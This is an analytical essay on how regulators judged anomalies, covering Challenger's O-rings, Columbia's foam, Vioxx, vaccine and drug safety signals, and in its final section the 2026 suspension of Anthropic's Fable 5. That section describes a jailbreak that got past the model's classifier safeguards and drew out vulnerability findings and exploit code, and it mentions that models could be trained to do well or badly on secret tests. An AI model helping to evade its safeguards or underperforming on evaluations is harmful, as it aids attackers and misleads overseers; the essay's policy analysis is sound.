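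NASA decided to fly four astronauts on Artemis II with the same shield design but a shorter skip. Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I* reports that NASA cut the planned distance from 2,300 nautical miles to about 1,700. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield researcher, objected that NASA still did not understand how the cracks would grow and should not risk a crew. The objection was serious because the new path would help only if NASA's explanation was at least roughly right. As part of its answer, NASA tested the structure beneath the Avcoat and concluded that the crew would survive even if large pieces of the shield came off. This gave NASA a further reason to expect the crew to survive, one that did not depend on its explanation for the cracks.

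Artemis II splashed down on April 10, 2026 (Gioino (2026), in *‘It’s 13 minutes of things that have to go right’*). Initial inspections found that the heat shield had lost much less char than on Artemis I, and in smaller pieces. The damage was consistent with laboratory tests done after the first flight, according to New Space Economy's *NASA's Post-Artemis II Mission Assessment* (2026). NASA (2026) planned closer inspections and a review of images taken during reentry. In September, an article reproduced in *SLS Raumschiff ORION Update-74* (2026) reported that the shield had "performed really well".

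The crew's survival, like Starliner's landing, is weak evidence about the risk. The condition of the shield is much better evidence, because NASA had predicted that a shorter skip would reduce the damage, and that prediction could easily have been wrong. One flight can't establish how often the shield would fail, but this one made NASA's explanation considerably more credible.

### When containment can stand in for explanation

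A regulator that always demanded a root cause would have kept the 787 on the ground for years, perhaps permanently. It would also give manufacturers a reason to settle too early on a convenient cause. Still, containing a fault is a reasonable substitute for explaining it only if engineers know the worst the fault can do. In the 787's case, they knew that a failing battery could release heat, pressure and gas, and that the aircraft could fly without the battery. Nobody could put a barrier around a Comet cabin that burst at 27,000 feet. Flying with the cabin unpressurized would have removed the pressure load, but the Comet could not then have carried passengers at the altitudes it was built for.

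Someone also needs to test the barrier by deliberately causing the failure in the final design, installed as it will be in service, under the worst conditions it could face. The NTSB recommended tests like this for future aircraft batteries. The 2006 nail test met almost none of these requirements, and it was worse than no test if its reassuring result discouraged anyone from doing a better one.

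A safeguard should work even if the favored explanation for the anomaly is wrong. Orion's new reentry path did not meet this condition by itself, but the structure under the heat shield did, if NASA's tests of it were sound. For the Doel 3 reactor, a calculation that assumed extra embrittlement served the same purpose, though it added no physical protection.

Finally, the regulator should decide before flights resume how many further failures it will accept, even if the barrier contains every one. Each failure is another chance for the barrier to fail, so if failures are ten times as common as expected, the chance that one gets through is also ten times as high. This risk is easy to overlook because a contained failure does no harm and can be mistaken for a success.

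## Setting an anomaly aside: when the judgement held and when it failed

People who see enough contained failures can come to regard them as normal. NASA did this with two faults in the space shuttle, and each eventually killed a crew. But regulators cannot fully investigate every odd result, and many that they set aside never matter again.

### Challenger's O-rings

The shuttle's two booster rockets were made of stacked steel segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings in each joint to keep burning gas from escaping. Neither NASA nor the boosters' maker, Morton Thiokol, expected the gas to touch the rings. Tests in 1977 showed that the joints opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted they would close. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, said leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, but NASA kept it. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found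 that gas had eroded one ring to a depth of 0.053 inches.

The Presidential Commission that investigated the Challenger accident traced how NASA came to accept such damage. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. This margin of about 5% became the reason to keep flying. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches, more than twice the worst erosion in those joints. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, agreed when a member of the Commission suggested that the limit for flying had risen along with the damage.

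The physicist Richard Feynman objected to the idea of a margin in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. Erosion on one flight had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge designed to carry three times its expected load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all. The rings were not designed to erode either, so nobody could be confident that the erosion would not go three times as deep next time. Officials also relied on a formula to predict erosion, but some of the measurements it was based on were twice what it predicted.

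Feynman was equally critical of the argument that earlier flights had carried the same risk and returned safely. By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which rules out only a failure rate above about 12%. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Twenty-four safe flights were too few to settle that disagreement, but the damaged rings supported the engineers, because a system that fails once in 100,000 flights should rarely come close to failing in its first 24.

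### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall far below freezing overnight. They recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to spring back into a gap. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later compared sealing a gap with it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack.

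NASA officials asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he couldn't. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's team then left the call for about half an hour. A senior manager asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company returned to the call and recommended launching.

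Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission that the engineers had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund said that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, and that he realized only days later that the roles had switched. No shuttle had flown below 53°F, so the engineers lacked the data to prove danger. Under the usual rule, that would have been a reason to wait, but the switch made it count in favor of launching.

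Challenger took off the next morning with its joints at about 31°F. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

### The flights missing from the comparison

That night, the managers compared the temperatures of the flights on which O-rings had shown damage. There were seven of these, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and they showed no clear pattern. The Commission added the flights without damage:

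| | 63°F or below | 66°F or above |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with O-ring damage | 4 | 3 |
| Flights without known damage | 0 | 17 |

The 17 include one flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that all four cold flights were among the seven with damage.

A change in NASA's leak tests does not account for the link between cold and damage. In early 1984 NASA raised the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks, which seemed to blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings. All four cold flights came after that change. But among the 15 flights at the higher pressure, damage occurred on all four cold flights and on only two of the 11 warm ones. If damage were unrelated to temperature, chance would produce that pattern about once in 90 times.

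The managers had some evidence for their position. Thiokol had fired three motors on the ground at 40 to 49°F without O-ring damage, though those motors had not gone through the leak check that seemed to damage the putty.

The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalyzed the flights in 1989. They used logistic regression, which assumes that the chance p of damage changes with temperature t according to

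ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × t

and finds the values of a and b that best fit the flights. Combining this with estimates of how often damage would lead to disaster, they put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F at no less than 13%. At 60°F it would have been about 2%. The University of Waterloo uses their paper to teach students what can happen when people judge a trend from only part of the data.

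The 13% figure is uncertain because it comes from extending the trend to 22°F below the coldest flight, but the decision did not require a precise figure. If waiting for 60°F would have cut the risk by 11 percentage points, it was worth doing unless the delay would have done more than a ninth as much harm as losing the shuttle and its crew. Mulloy reportedly complained that Thiokol's limit would prevent a launch until April, but a shuttle had taken off at 58°F 16 days earlier.

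### Normalization of deviance

The Commission blamed poor communication and managers who had overridden their engineers. Ten years after the accident, the sociologist Diane Vaughan published a study of the launch decision, which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses. She found that engineers and managers had mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the popular idea that managers had knowingly broken them to meet a schedule. They examined each case of damage, calculated a margin, presented it at a review and obtained approval. When the shuttle came back safely, the damage they had accepted became the starting point for the next decision. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance".

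Much of the Commission's own evidence fits her account. In 1982 NASA formally recognized that the second O-ring might not work as a backup, then approved a waiver so the shuttle could keep flying. In 1985, after gas got past one ring and eroded the ring behind it, NASA made the problem a "launch constraint", which was supposed to stop flights until someone dealt with it. Mulloy waived the constraint for six launches in a row.

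But NASA's procedures also broke down. The officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the constraint or the waivers. In December 1985 Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a memo asking for the O-ring problem to be marked as closed in the tracking system, although nobody had solved it. When the Commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it."

Vaughan's explanation is more worrying for a regulator than simple rule-breaking would be, because stricter enforcement would not have been enough. NASA's rules described how engineers should justify another flight but specified no amount of damage at which flights had to stop.

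### Columbia's foam

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the front of the left wing.

The shuttle's design requirements did not allow debris from the tank to hit the orbiter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board nevertheless found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures. Shuttles kept landing with dents in their heat-resistant tiles, technicians repaired them, and NASA came to treat the dents as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters. Managers had classified earlier losses from that spot as in-flight anomalies, but this time they only asked for a study and let its deadline slip until after Columbia's launch.

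While Columbia was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a computer program that had been tested only on far smaller pieces of debris. Some wanted military satellites or telescopes to take pictures of the wing. Managers dropped the requests, partly because nobody could show that the pictures were necessary. As with Challenger, engineers had to show that there was a danger before they could get evidence that might confirm it.

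After the Columbia accident, investigators fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across. NASA could have done this test years earlier. In 1988, according to *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, the head of its mission-safety office and some astronauts were already worried about the heat-protection tiles, and NASA allowed an outside risk analysis of them. The foam that caused the accident hit a carbon panel rather than a tile, but anyone worried about debris hitting the tiles had a reason to ask what it would do to the panels.

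### Rofecoxib and the naproxen explanation

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx. It was supposed to be easier on the stomach than older drugs, and in 2000 a trial called VIGOR, with about 8,100 arthritis patients, confirmed that it was. But 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on the older painkiller naproxen. (The journal article that reported the trial left out three of the 20, which happened after a cutoff date.)

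Chance would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, only about once in 650 trials. The two main explanations left were that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favored the second, which was plausible because naproxen makes platelets less likely to clump together, much as aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show which explanation was right.

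The size of the difference should have raised doubts, though. If rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented about 80% of heart attacks. If rofecoxib had no effect and naproxen prevented only a third, roughly what trials had suggested for aspirin, a split as lopsided as VIGOR's would occur in only about one in 75 trials. Naproxen could have explained part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

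After the drug's withdrawal, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, combined the trials in the order in which their results had become available. They concluded that the danger was clear by the end of 2000 and that Merck should have withdrawn rofecoxib years earlier. AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* reproduced their main results:

| Rofecoxib compared with | Relative risk of a heart attack | 95% range |
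|---|---|---|
| All alternatives | 2.24 | 1.24 to 4.02 |
| Naproxen | 2.93 | 1.36 to 6.33 |
| Other anti-inflammatory painkillers | 1.55 | 0.55 to 4.36 |
| Placebo | 1.04 | 0.34 to 3.12 |

Critics, including Merck, objected to combining these comparisons. The clear excess of heart attacks was in the comparison with naproxen, as expected under Merck's explanation, while the best estimate for the comparison with placebo was almost no increase. Jüni and colleagues replied that the differences between the comparisons could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). But with so few heart attacks, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

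In fairness to Merck, the trials available in 2000 did not prove that rofecoxib was worse than placebo, but they were also far from showing that it was safe. The range of estimates for the comparison with placebo includes a tripling of the risk. Because the drug had many alternatives and millions of users, that uncertainty was a strong reason to find out quickly whether it was harmful.

### What would have tested it

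The obvious test was to compare rofecoxib with something other than naproxen. If the drug doubled the rate of heart attacks from 4 to 8 per 1,000 patients a year, a one-year trial with about 11,000 patients, only somewhat larger than VIGOR, would have had an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Doctors could not have left patients in severe pain on a placebo for a year, but they could have given the comparison group another painkiller, or recruited people who were taking rofecoxib for some other purpose.

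Existing medical records offered a faster but weaker test. Relias Media's *A Modern Day Faustus* describes a 2002 study of more than 200,000 people in Tennessee's Medicaid program, which compared users of rofecoxib with people who took no such painkiller. The study suggested that high doses might increase the risk of serious heart disease. It was not conclusive, because people who take painkillers differ in other ways from those who don't, but naproxen could not explain the result because the comparison group wasn't taking it.

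The decisive evidence came from a trial that Merck had started to see whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon. It tested the drug against placebo in about 2,600 people. By September 2004, 46 people on rofecoxib had had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug.

Merck said that the risk from rofecoxib appeared only after 18 months of daily use. Patient Care later reported that the company had used the wrong statistical test, and that the risk apparently began early. In a later analysis of 31 trials, which Managed Healthcare Executive summarized, heart attacks were about twice as common on rofecoxib as on placebo.

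### The 2023 stroke signal

On January 13, 2023, the CDC and the FDA announced a possible link between Pfizer's updated COVID-19 booster and strokes in people aged 65 and over. The Vaccine Safety Datalink had recorded 130 strokes caused by blocked arteries in the three weeks after vaccination and 92 in the next three, among about 550,000 people. The agencies kept recommending the booster.

A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would arise by chance about once in 80 comparisons. The Datalink tests so many illnesses and vaccines that a false alarm somewhere was quite likely. But if the excess was real, it meant about 70 extra strokes per million people vaccinated, far too many to dismiss just because false alarms are common.

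The agencies had a better reason for calm in the other data. An effect that large should also have appeared in Medicare's records, which covered millions of vaccinated older people, but it did not appear there, in Veterans Affairs records, in Pfizer's database or in reports from other countries. In the Datalink itself, the number of strokes in the later three weeks was unusually low, which made the first three look worse. A later study of Medicare patients found no overall link, but it did find a small possible increase among some people who had received a high-dose flu vaccine on the same day, so the question was not fully settled.

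This fits wider experience with such comparisons. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, by authors from the vaccine industry, reports that when companies compared observed with expected illnesses after COVID-19 vaccination, some ratios were raised but none led to a confirmed side effect. The authors' employers had an interest in that finding, but it is what one would expect from a method that makes a very large number of comparisons. The early signals that European regulators examined in 2021 all came from ordinary surveillance, mostly reports of individual cases.

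### Rosiglitazone

The diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) is a less clear-cut example. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43% (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%). In September 2010 the FDA restricted it to patients who could not control their blood sugar with other drugs. European regulators went further, and *Human induced pluripotent stem cell-based microphysiological tissue models of myocardium and liver* lists rosiglitazone among drugs withdrawn there because of heart attacks and deaths.

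RECORD, a large trial by the drug's maker, GlaxoSmithKline, did not show an overall increase in cardiovascular deaths and hospital stays. But its patients and doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone, and an FDA reviewer thought some cases had been handled in ways that favored the drug. So the FDA had researchers at Duke University reclassify the deaths, heart attacks and strokes without knowing which treatment each patient had received. Their results closely matched the originals, and the FDA lifted most of the restrictions in November 2013.

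Duke's review answered the complaint about bias in classifying cases, but RECORD still had too few heart attacks to rule out an increase in risk of more than half. It is therefore too strong to call the 2010 restriction a false alarm. It was a reasonable response to weak evidence of a serious harm, especially since patients could take a similar drug, pioglitazone. Lifting the restriction made little practical difference, because most doctors had already stopped prescribing rosiglitazone.

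### How often signals matter

How important drug signals look depends on which ones are counted. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar and colleagues, 2022) examined 603 signals that the FDA published from 2008 to 2019. The agency had resolved 413 of them by the end of 2021, and 78% of those led to regulatory action. Nearly all of these actions included a change to the drug's label.

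Newer European figures start earlier in the process. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail in 2025. The EMA's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, of which the EMA's staff had contributed 33 and national regulators 27:

| Outcome for the 60 confirmed signals | Number |
|---|---|
| Updated product information | 26 |
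| Routine monitoring only | 12 |
| Formal review of the medicine | 1 |
| Still under assessment at the end of the year | 21 |

Only about 3% of the potential signals that EMA staff reviewed became confirmed signals, but about 70% of the confirmed signals that the committee finished assessing led to action. Screening also explains the high American figure of 78%, since the FDA publishes signals only after deciding to evaluate them. Signals from companies were confirmed even less often than those EMA staff reviewed. Of the 61 separate notices that companies sent European regulators between 2018 and 2025, 13 were valid and one became a confirmed signal.

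Regulatory action also doesn't prove that a drug caused the harm. Dhodapkar and colleagues looked for published research on a subset of the signals and found it for 57 resolved signals. Only 17 of these had at least one study that supported the FDA's action. The FDA may have had unpublished data or acted on weak evidence. Weak evidence can be enough for a label change, because a warning is a much less drastic step than a withdrawal.

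More serious actions are less common, but not rare. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, followed 560 new drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 for a median of 12 years. For 130 of them (23%), the FDA withdrew the drug over safety, added its most prominent type of warning or issued a public safety communication. A regulator who dismissed every signal about an approved drug as noise would therefore often be wrong.

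### Hindsight and the anomalies nobody remembers

People who know how a decision turned out tend to exaggerate how predictable the outcome was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by giving people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas. He told different groups that the war had ended in different ways, and each group tended to think the ending it was given had been likely all along.

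*Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA center that managed the boosters, summarizes the Challenger Commission as finding that managers had failed to prevent a "predictable accident". The danger was foreseeable, because Boisjoly foresaw it. But if the chance of disaster was 13%, the same decision would have ended safely about seven times in eight, and it would have been just as bad. After a safe flight, few people would have heard of the conference call, and the launch might have become one more argument for flying in the cold.

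Studying only the anomalies that led to disaster causes a related problem. Suppose engineers set aside 1,000 anomalies, and 10 later cause disasters. Suppose also that some engineer had objected in writing to 60% of the harmless anomalies and 60% of the dangerous ones. Investigators who study the 10 disasters will find six ignored warnings and may conclude that written objections predict disaster. They won't see the 594 objections to anomalies that did no harm. NASA's managers made the same mistake with the O-rings when they looked only at flights with damage.

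It also makes later reanalyses look more impressive than they are. In 1988 the National Academies used the O-rings to illustrate how trend analysis and risk assessment could work. By then everyone knew which part of the shuttle to examine and that temperature was the variable to plot. An engineer in 1985 would have had to check many parts against many variables, and some of those comparisons would have shown trends by chance.

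The Challenger decision still can't be excused on the grounds that the danger was clear only in hindsight. The day before the launch, engineers had already correctly identified the O-rings as the part at risk and temperature as the variable that mattered. The managers needed only to add the flights without O-ring damage to their comparison.

### What the better dismissals had in common

Asking whether anyone objected, or whether the outcome was bad, is not a good way to judge a dismissal. It is more useful to ask whether anyone tried to prove the reassuring explanation wrong:

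| Anomaly | Reassuring explanation | A test that could have proved it wrong | When the evidence came |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-ring erosion | The rings would still seal | Fire a full-size booster joint at the forecast temperature | After the accident |
| Foam strikes | Foam causes only repairable damage | Fire a large piece of foam at a wing panel | After the accident |
| Heart attacks in VIGOR | Naproxen protects the heart | Compare rofecoxib with placebo or another painkiller | Four years later, from a trial with another purpose |
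| Strokes after the booster | Chance | Look for the excess in other medical records | By the time of the announcement |

The test has to address the actual danger. Thiokol tested its O-rings, and on the night before the launch its managers took comfort from knowing that a ring with a large piece cut out would still seal. But the engineers worried that a cold ring would move too slowly, and cutting pieces out of a ring could not test for that. In 1980 a NASA committee had recommended firing full-size motors at temperatures from 40°F to 90°F. NASA replied that its existing and planned tests were sufficient.

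It also helps if the evidence comes from an independent source. The Medicare records were useful because they covered different strokes from the ones that had raised the alarm. Duke's review of RECORD was less independent, since new reviewers judged the same patients. Both are better than asking the people who proposed an explanation to recheck the data that suggested it.

Finally, whoever sets an anomaly aside should say beforehand what result would change their mind. The FDA did this for new diabetes drugs after the rosiglitazone dispute began. Its 2008 guidance asked companies to rule out an 80% increase in cardiovascular risk before approval and, usually, a 30% increase afterward. The limits were debatable and the trials were expensive, but a company could not raise the limit after seeing its results, which is what NASA had done with the O-rings.

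## How anomalies in frontier AI models were handled in 2026

In 2026 the US government and AI companies had to decide whether odd results from frontier AI models were reason enough to stop a model. In June the government forced one model offline over a single report about its safeguards. In September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shelved another after its own tests. The government had published no rule for when such results should lead to a model being stopped.

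### A voluntary review

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Two months earlier, the AI company Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into attacks. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

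Trump specified in the order that nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The order therefore has no procedure for stopping a release if government testers find something alarming. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to find the risks.

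The tests also cover only one kind of danger, skill at hacking, so a model would not qualify for review just because it deceived its users.

### Four days of Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against misuse. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful help with hacking. Anthropic set them to also block many harmless requests, so that someone who got slightly past them would usually reach only harmless material.

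According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, outside companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the release. A jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards, and none of the testers found a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of harmful help. Anthropic had said at launch that no model could be fully resistant to jailbreaks and that it expected people to find some.

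Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found one. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon told Anthropic promptly, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did, but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

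On June 12 officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, then gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. Under the letter, the company needed government approval before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. The US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier AI model.

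### The government's reasons

According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the national security concern, so outsiders had to infer the government's grounds from officials' later statements.

Most officials cited the jailbreak as the reason for the export controls on Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

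Officials may also have worried about China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, reported that the government had approved 111 organizations to use Mythos and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having Chinese ties. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. But concern about China would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. Mythos 5 never had most of Fable 5's safeguards, so a way around those safeguards was a poor reason to restrict it.

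Anthropic and the Defense Department were also already in a dispute. Earlier in the year, the department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Nothing public proves that this dispute influenced the order, but nobody can rule it out because the government didn't state its reasons.

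In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that no other agencies had conducted a review and that the law did not require one.

Each of these concerns would require a different remedy, such as better safeguards against a jailbreak or stricter vetting of a partner under suspicion. A company that doesn't know which concern led to the order can't know what would get the order lifted.

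### Was it a false alarm?

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every developer's safeguards have such gaps, so the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

This is an argument about the likelihood ratio. If nearly every frontier model has a narrow jailbreak, finding one in Fable 5 is hardly any evidence that its safeguards were worse than expected. The jailbreak may not even have been an anomaly by the definition used for drugs and aircraft, because Anthropic had predicted that people would find jailbreaks.

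The government had a reasonable answer, which was that a gap in safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous. Safeguards good enough for an ordinary model could be inadequate for one that hacks better than nearly all human experts. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos.

The important question was whether the jailbreak had unlocked any of Mythos's unusual abilities. One way to find out was to check whether weaker models could do the same things. Amazon's report described several software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified and included code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all eight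 other models Anthropic tested could produce the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's less capable models.

Anthropic, which was valued at $965 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public, had an obvious interest in this result. But it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the model had given the researchers the kind of help defenders need. Bracy described a letter in which nearly 80 security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders.

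The comparison showed only what the jailbreak had unlocked so far. On June 12 nobody could be sure that the same method would fail on more dangerous tasks. Suppose officials put the chance that it would work at 5%. A halt would then be worthwhile if the harm it prevented in the bad case was more than 20 times the harm it caused. That is easy to believe of a halt lasting a day or two when the model might help someone attack a bank or a power grid.

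It is harder to believe for two and a half weeks. Government testers could have used the first few days to try the method on harder tasks. If they had found nothing and lowered the chance of harm to 0.5%, the harm would have had to be 200 times the cost of the order to justify keeping it in place. A narrower order might also have been enough. Anthropic now sends blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the government could have asked it to do this temporarily for all requests related to hacking. That would have relied on classifiers that officials had just learned to distrust, but most users would not have been affected.

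On the public evidence, the order was probably a false alarm, though it was much easier to excuse on its first day than on its last. Anthropic was probably right about the jailbreak, but officials had good reason not to take its word for it. The company also made the order more likely by refusing to pause access. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had done so or fixed the problem.

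### The legal case for the order

Some lawyers defended the government's authority. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that frontier models, which have both civilian and military uses, are exactly the kind of product these controls exist to govern. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal framework was at least plausible. The Commerce Department can impose a license requirement immediately by letter, and had already done so to block sales of advanced chips to China.

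Rozenshtein was less sure that the framework covered this order. When people use a model over the internet, the model stays on the company's servers, and export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software that way. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to some remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The R Street Institute, a think tank, objected on practical grounds that export controls work by tracking physical goods, and software has no serial numbers to follow across a border.

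### The return

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of US organizations on June 26. The group included more than 100 organizations, federal agencies among them, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic described their view accurately, it's awkward for the government, because their praise covers the safeguards that were in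 place on June 12.

The fix doesn't match either side's account of the danger. If Anthropic was right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, so blocking it improved safety only slightly. If the government was right, one new classifier was not enough, because someone could find another jailbreak. Officials had reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. The officials accepted something much weaker and did not say why it was enough. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote only that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

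The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained mainly that nobody knew what had made the model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough. Cato dislikes FDA-style approval and considers it a bad fit for AI, but it thought the Fable 5 process was in some ways worse, because a regulator acting under a statute has to give public reasons and allow an appeal.

The real problem with the controls on Fable 5 was the continued lack of explanation, rather than speed or initial silence. When Kessler testified in July, he cited an evaluation without saying what it had found. The controls lasted only 18 days, and the FDA can take longer than that to give a company written reasons for a clinical hold, but it does eventually have to give them.

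### From a voluntary framework to de facto licensing

On August 3 the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Three days later Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish the framework.

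More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to release its AI testing framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). The framework was still secret a month later, when Democrats in Congress pressed for answers (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the White House then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

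Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because publishing them would reveal which hacking tasks the government fears most and let developers train their models to do well or badly on them. But these reasons don't justify hiding what happens after a model crosses the threshold, or how a developer can challenge the result.

In an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Adam Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". He gave the fuller argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argued that the government now determined the standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when its developer could release it, and that these steps together amounted to licensing, although none did alone.

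The best evidence for this is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused a similar request. Kessler later made the threat fairly explicit when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

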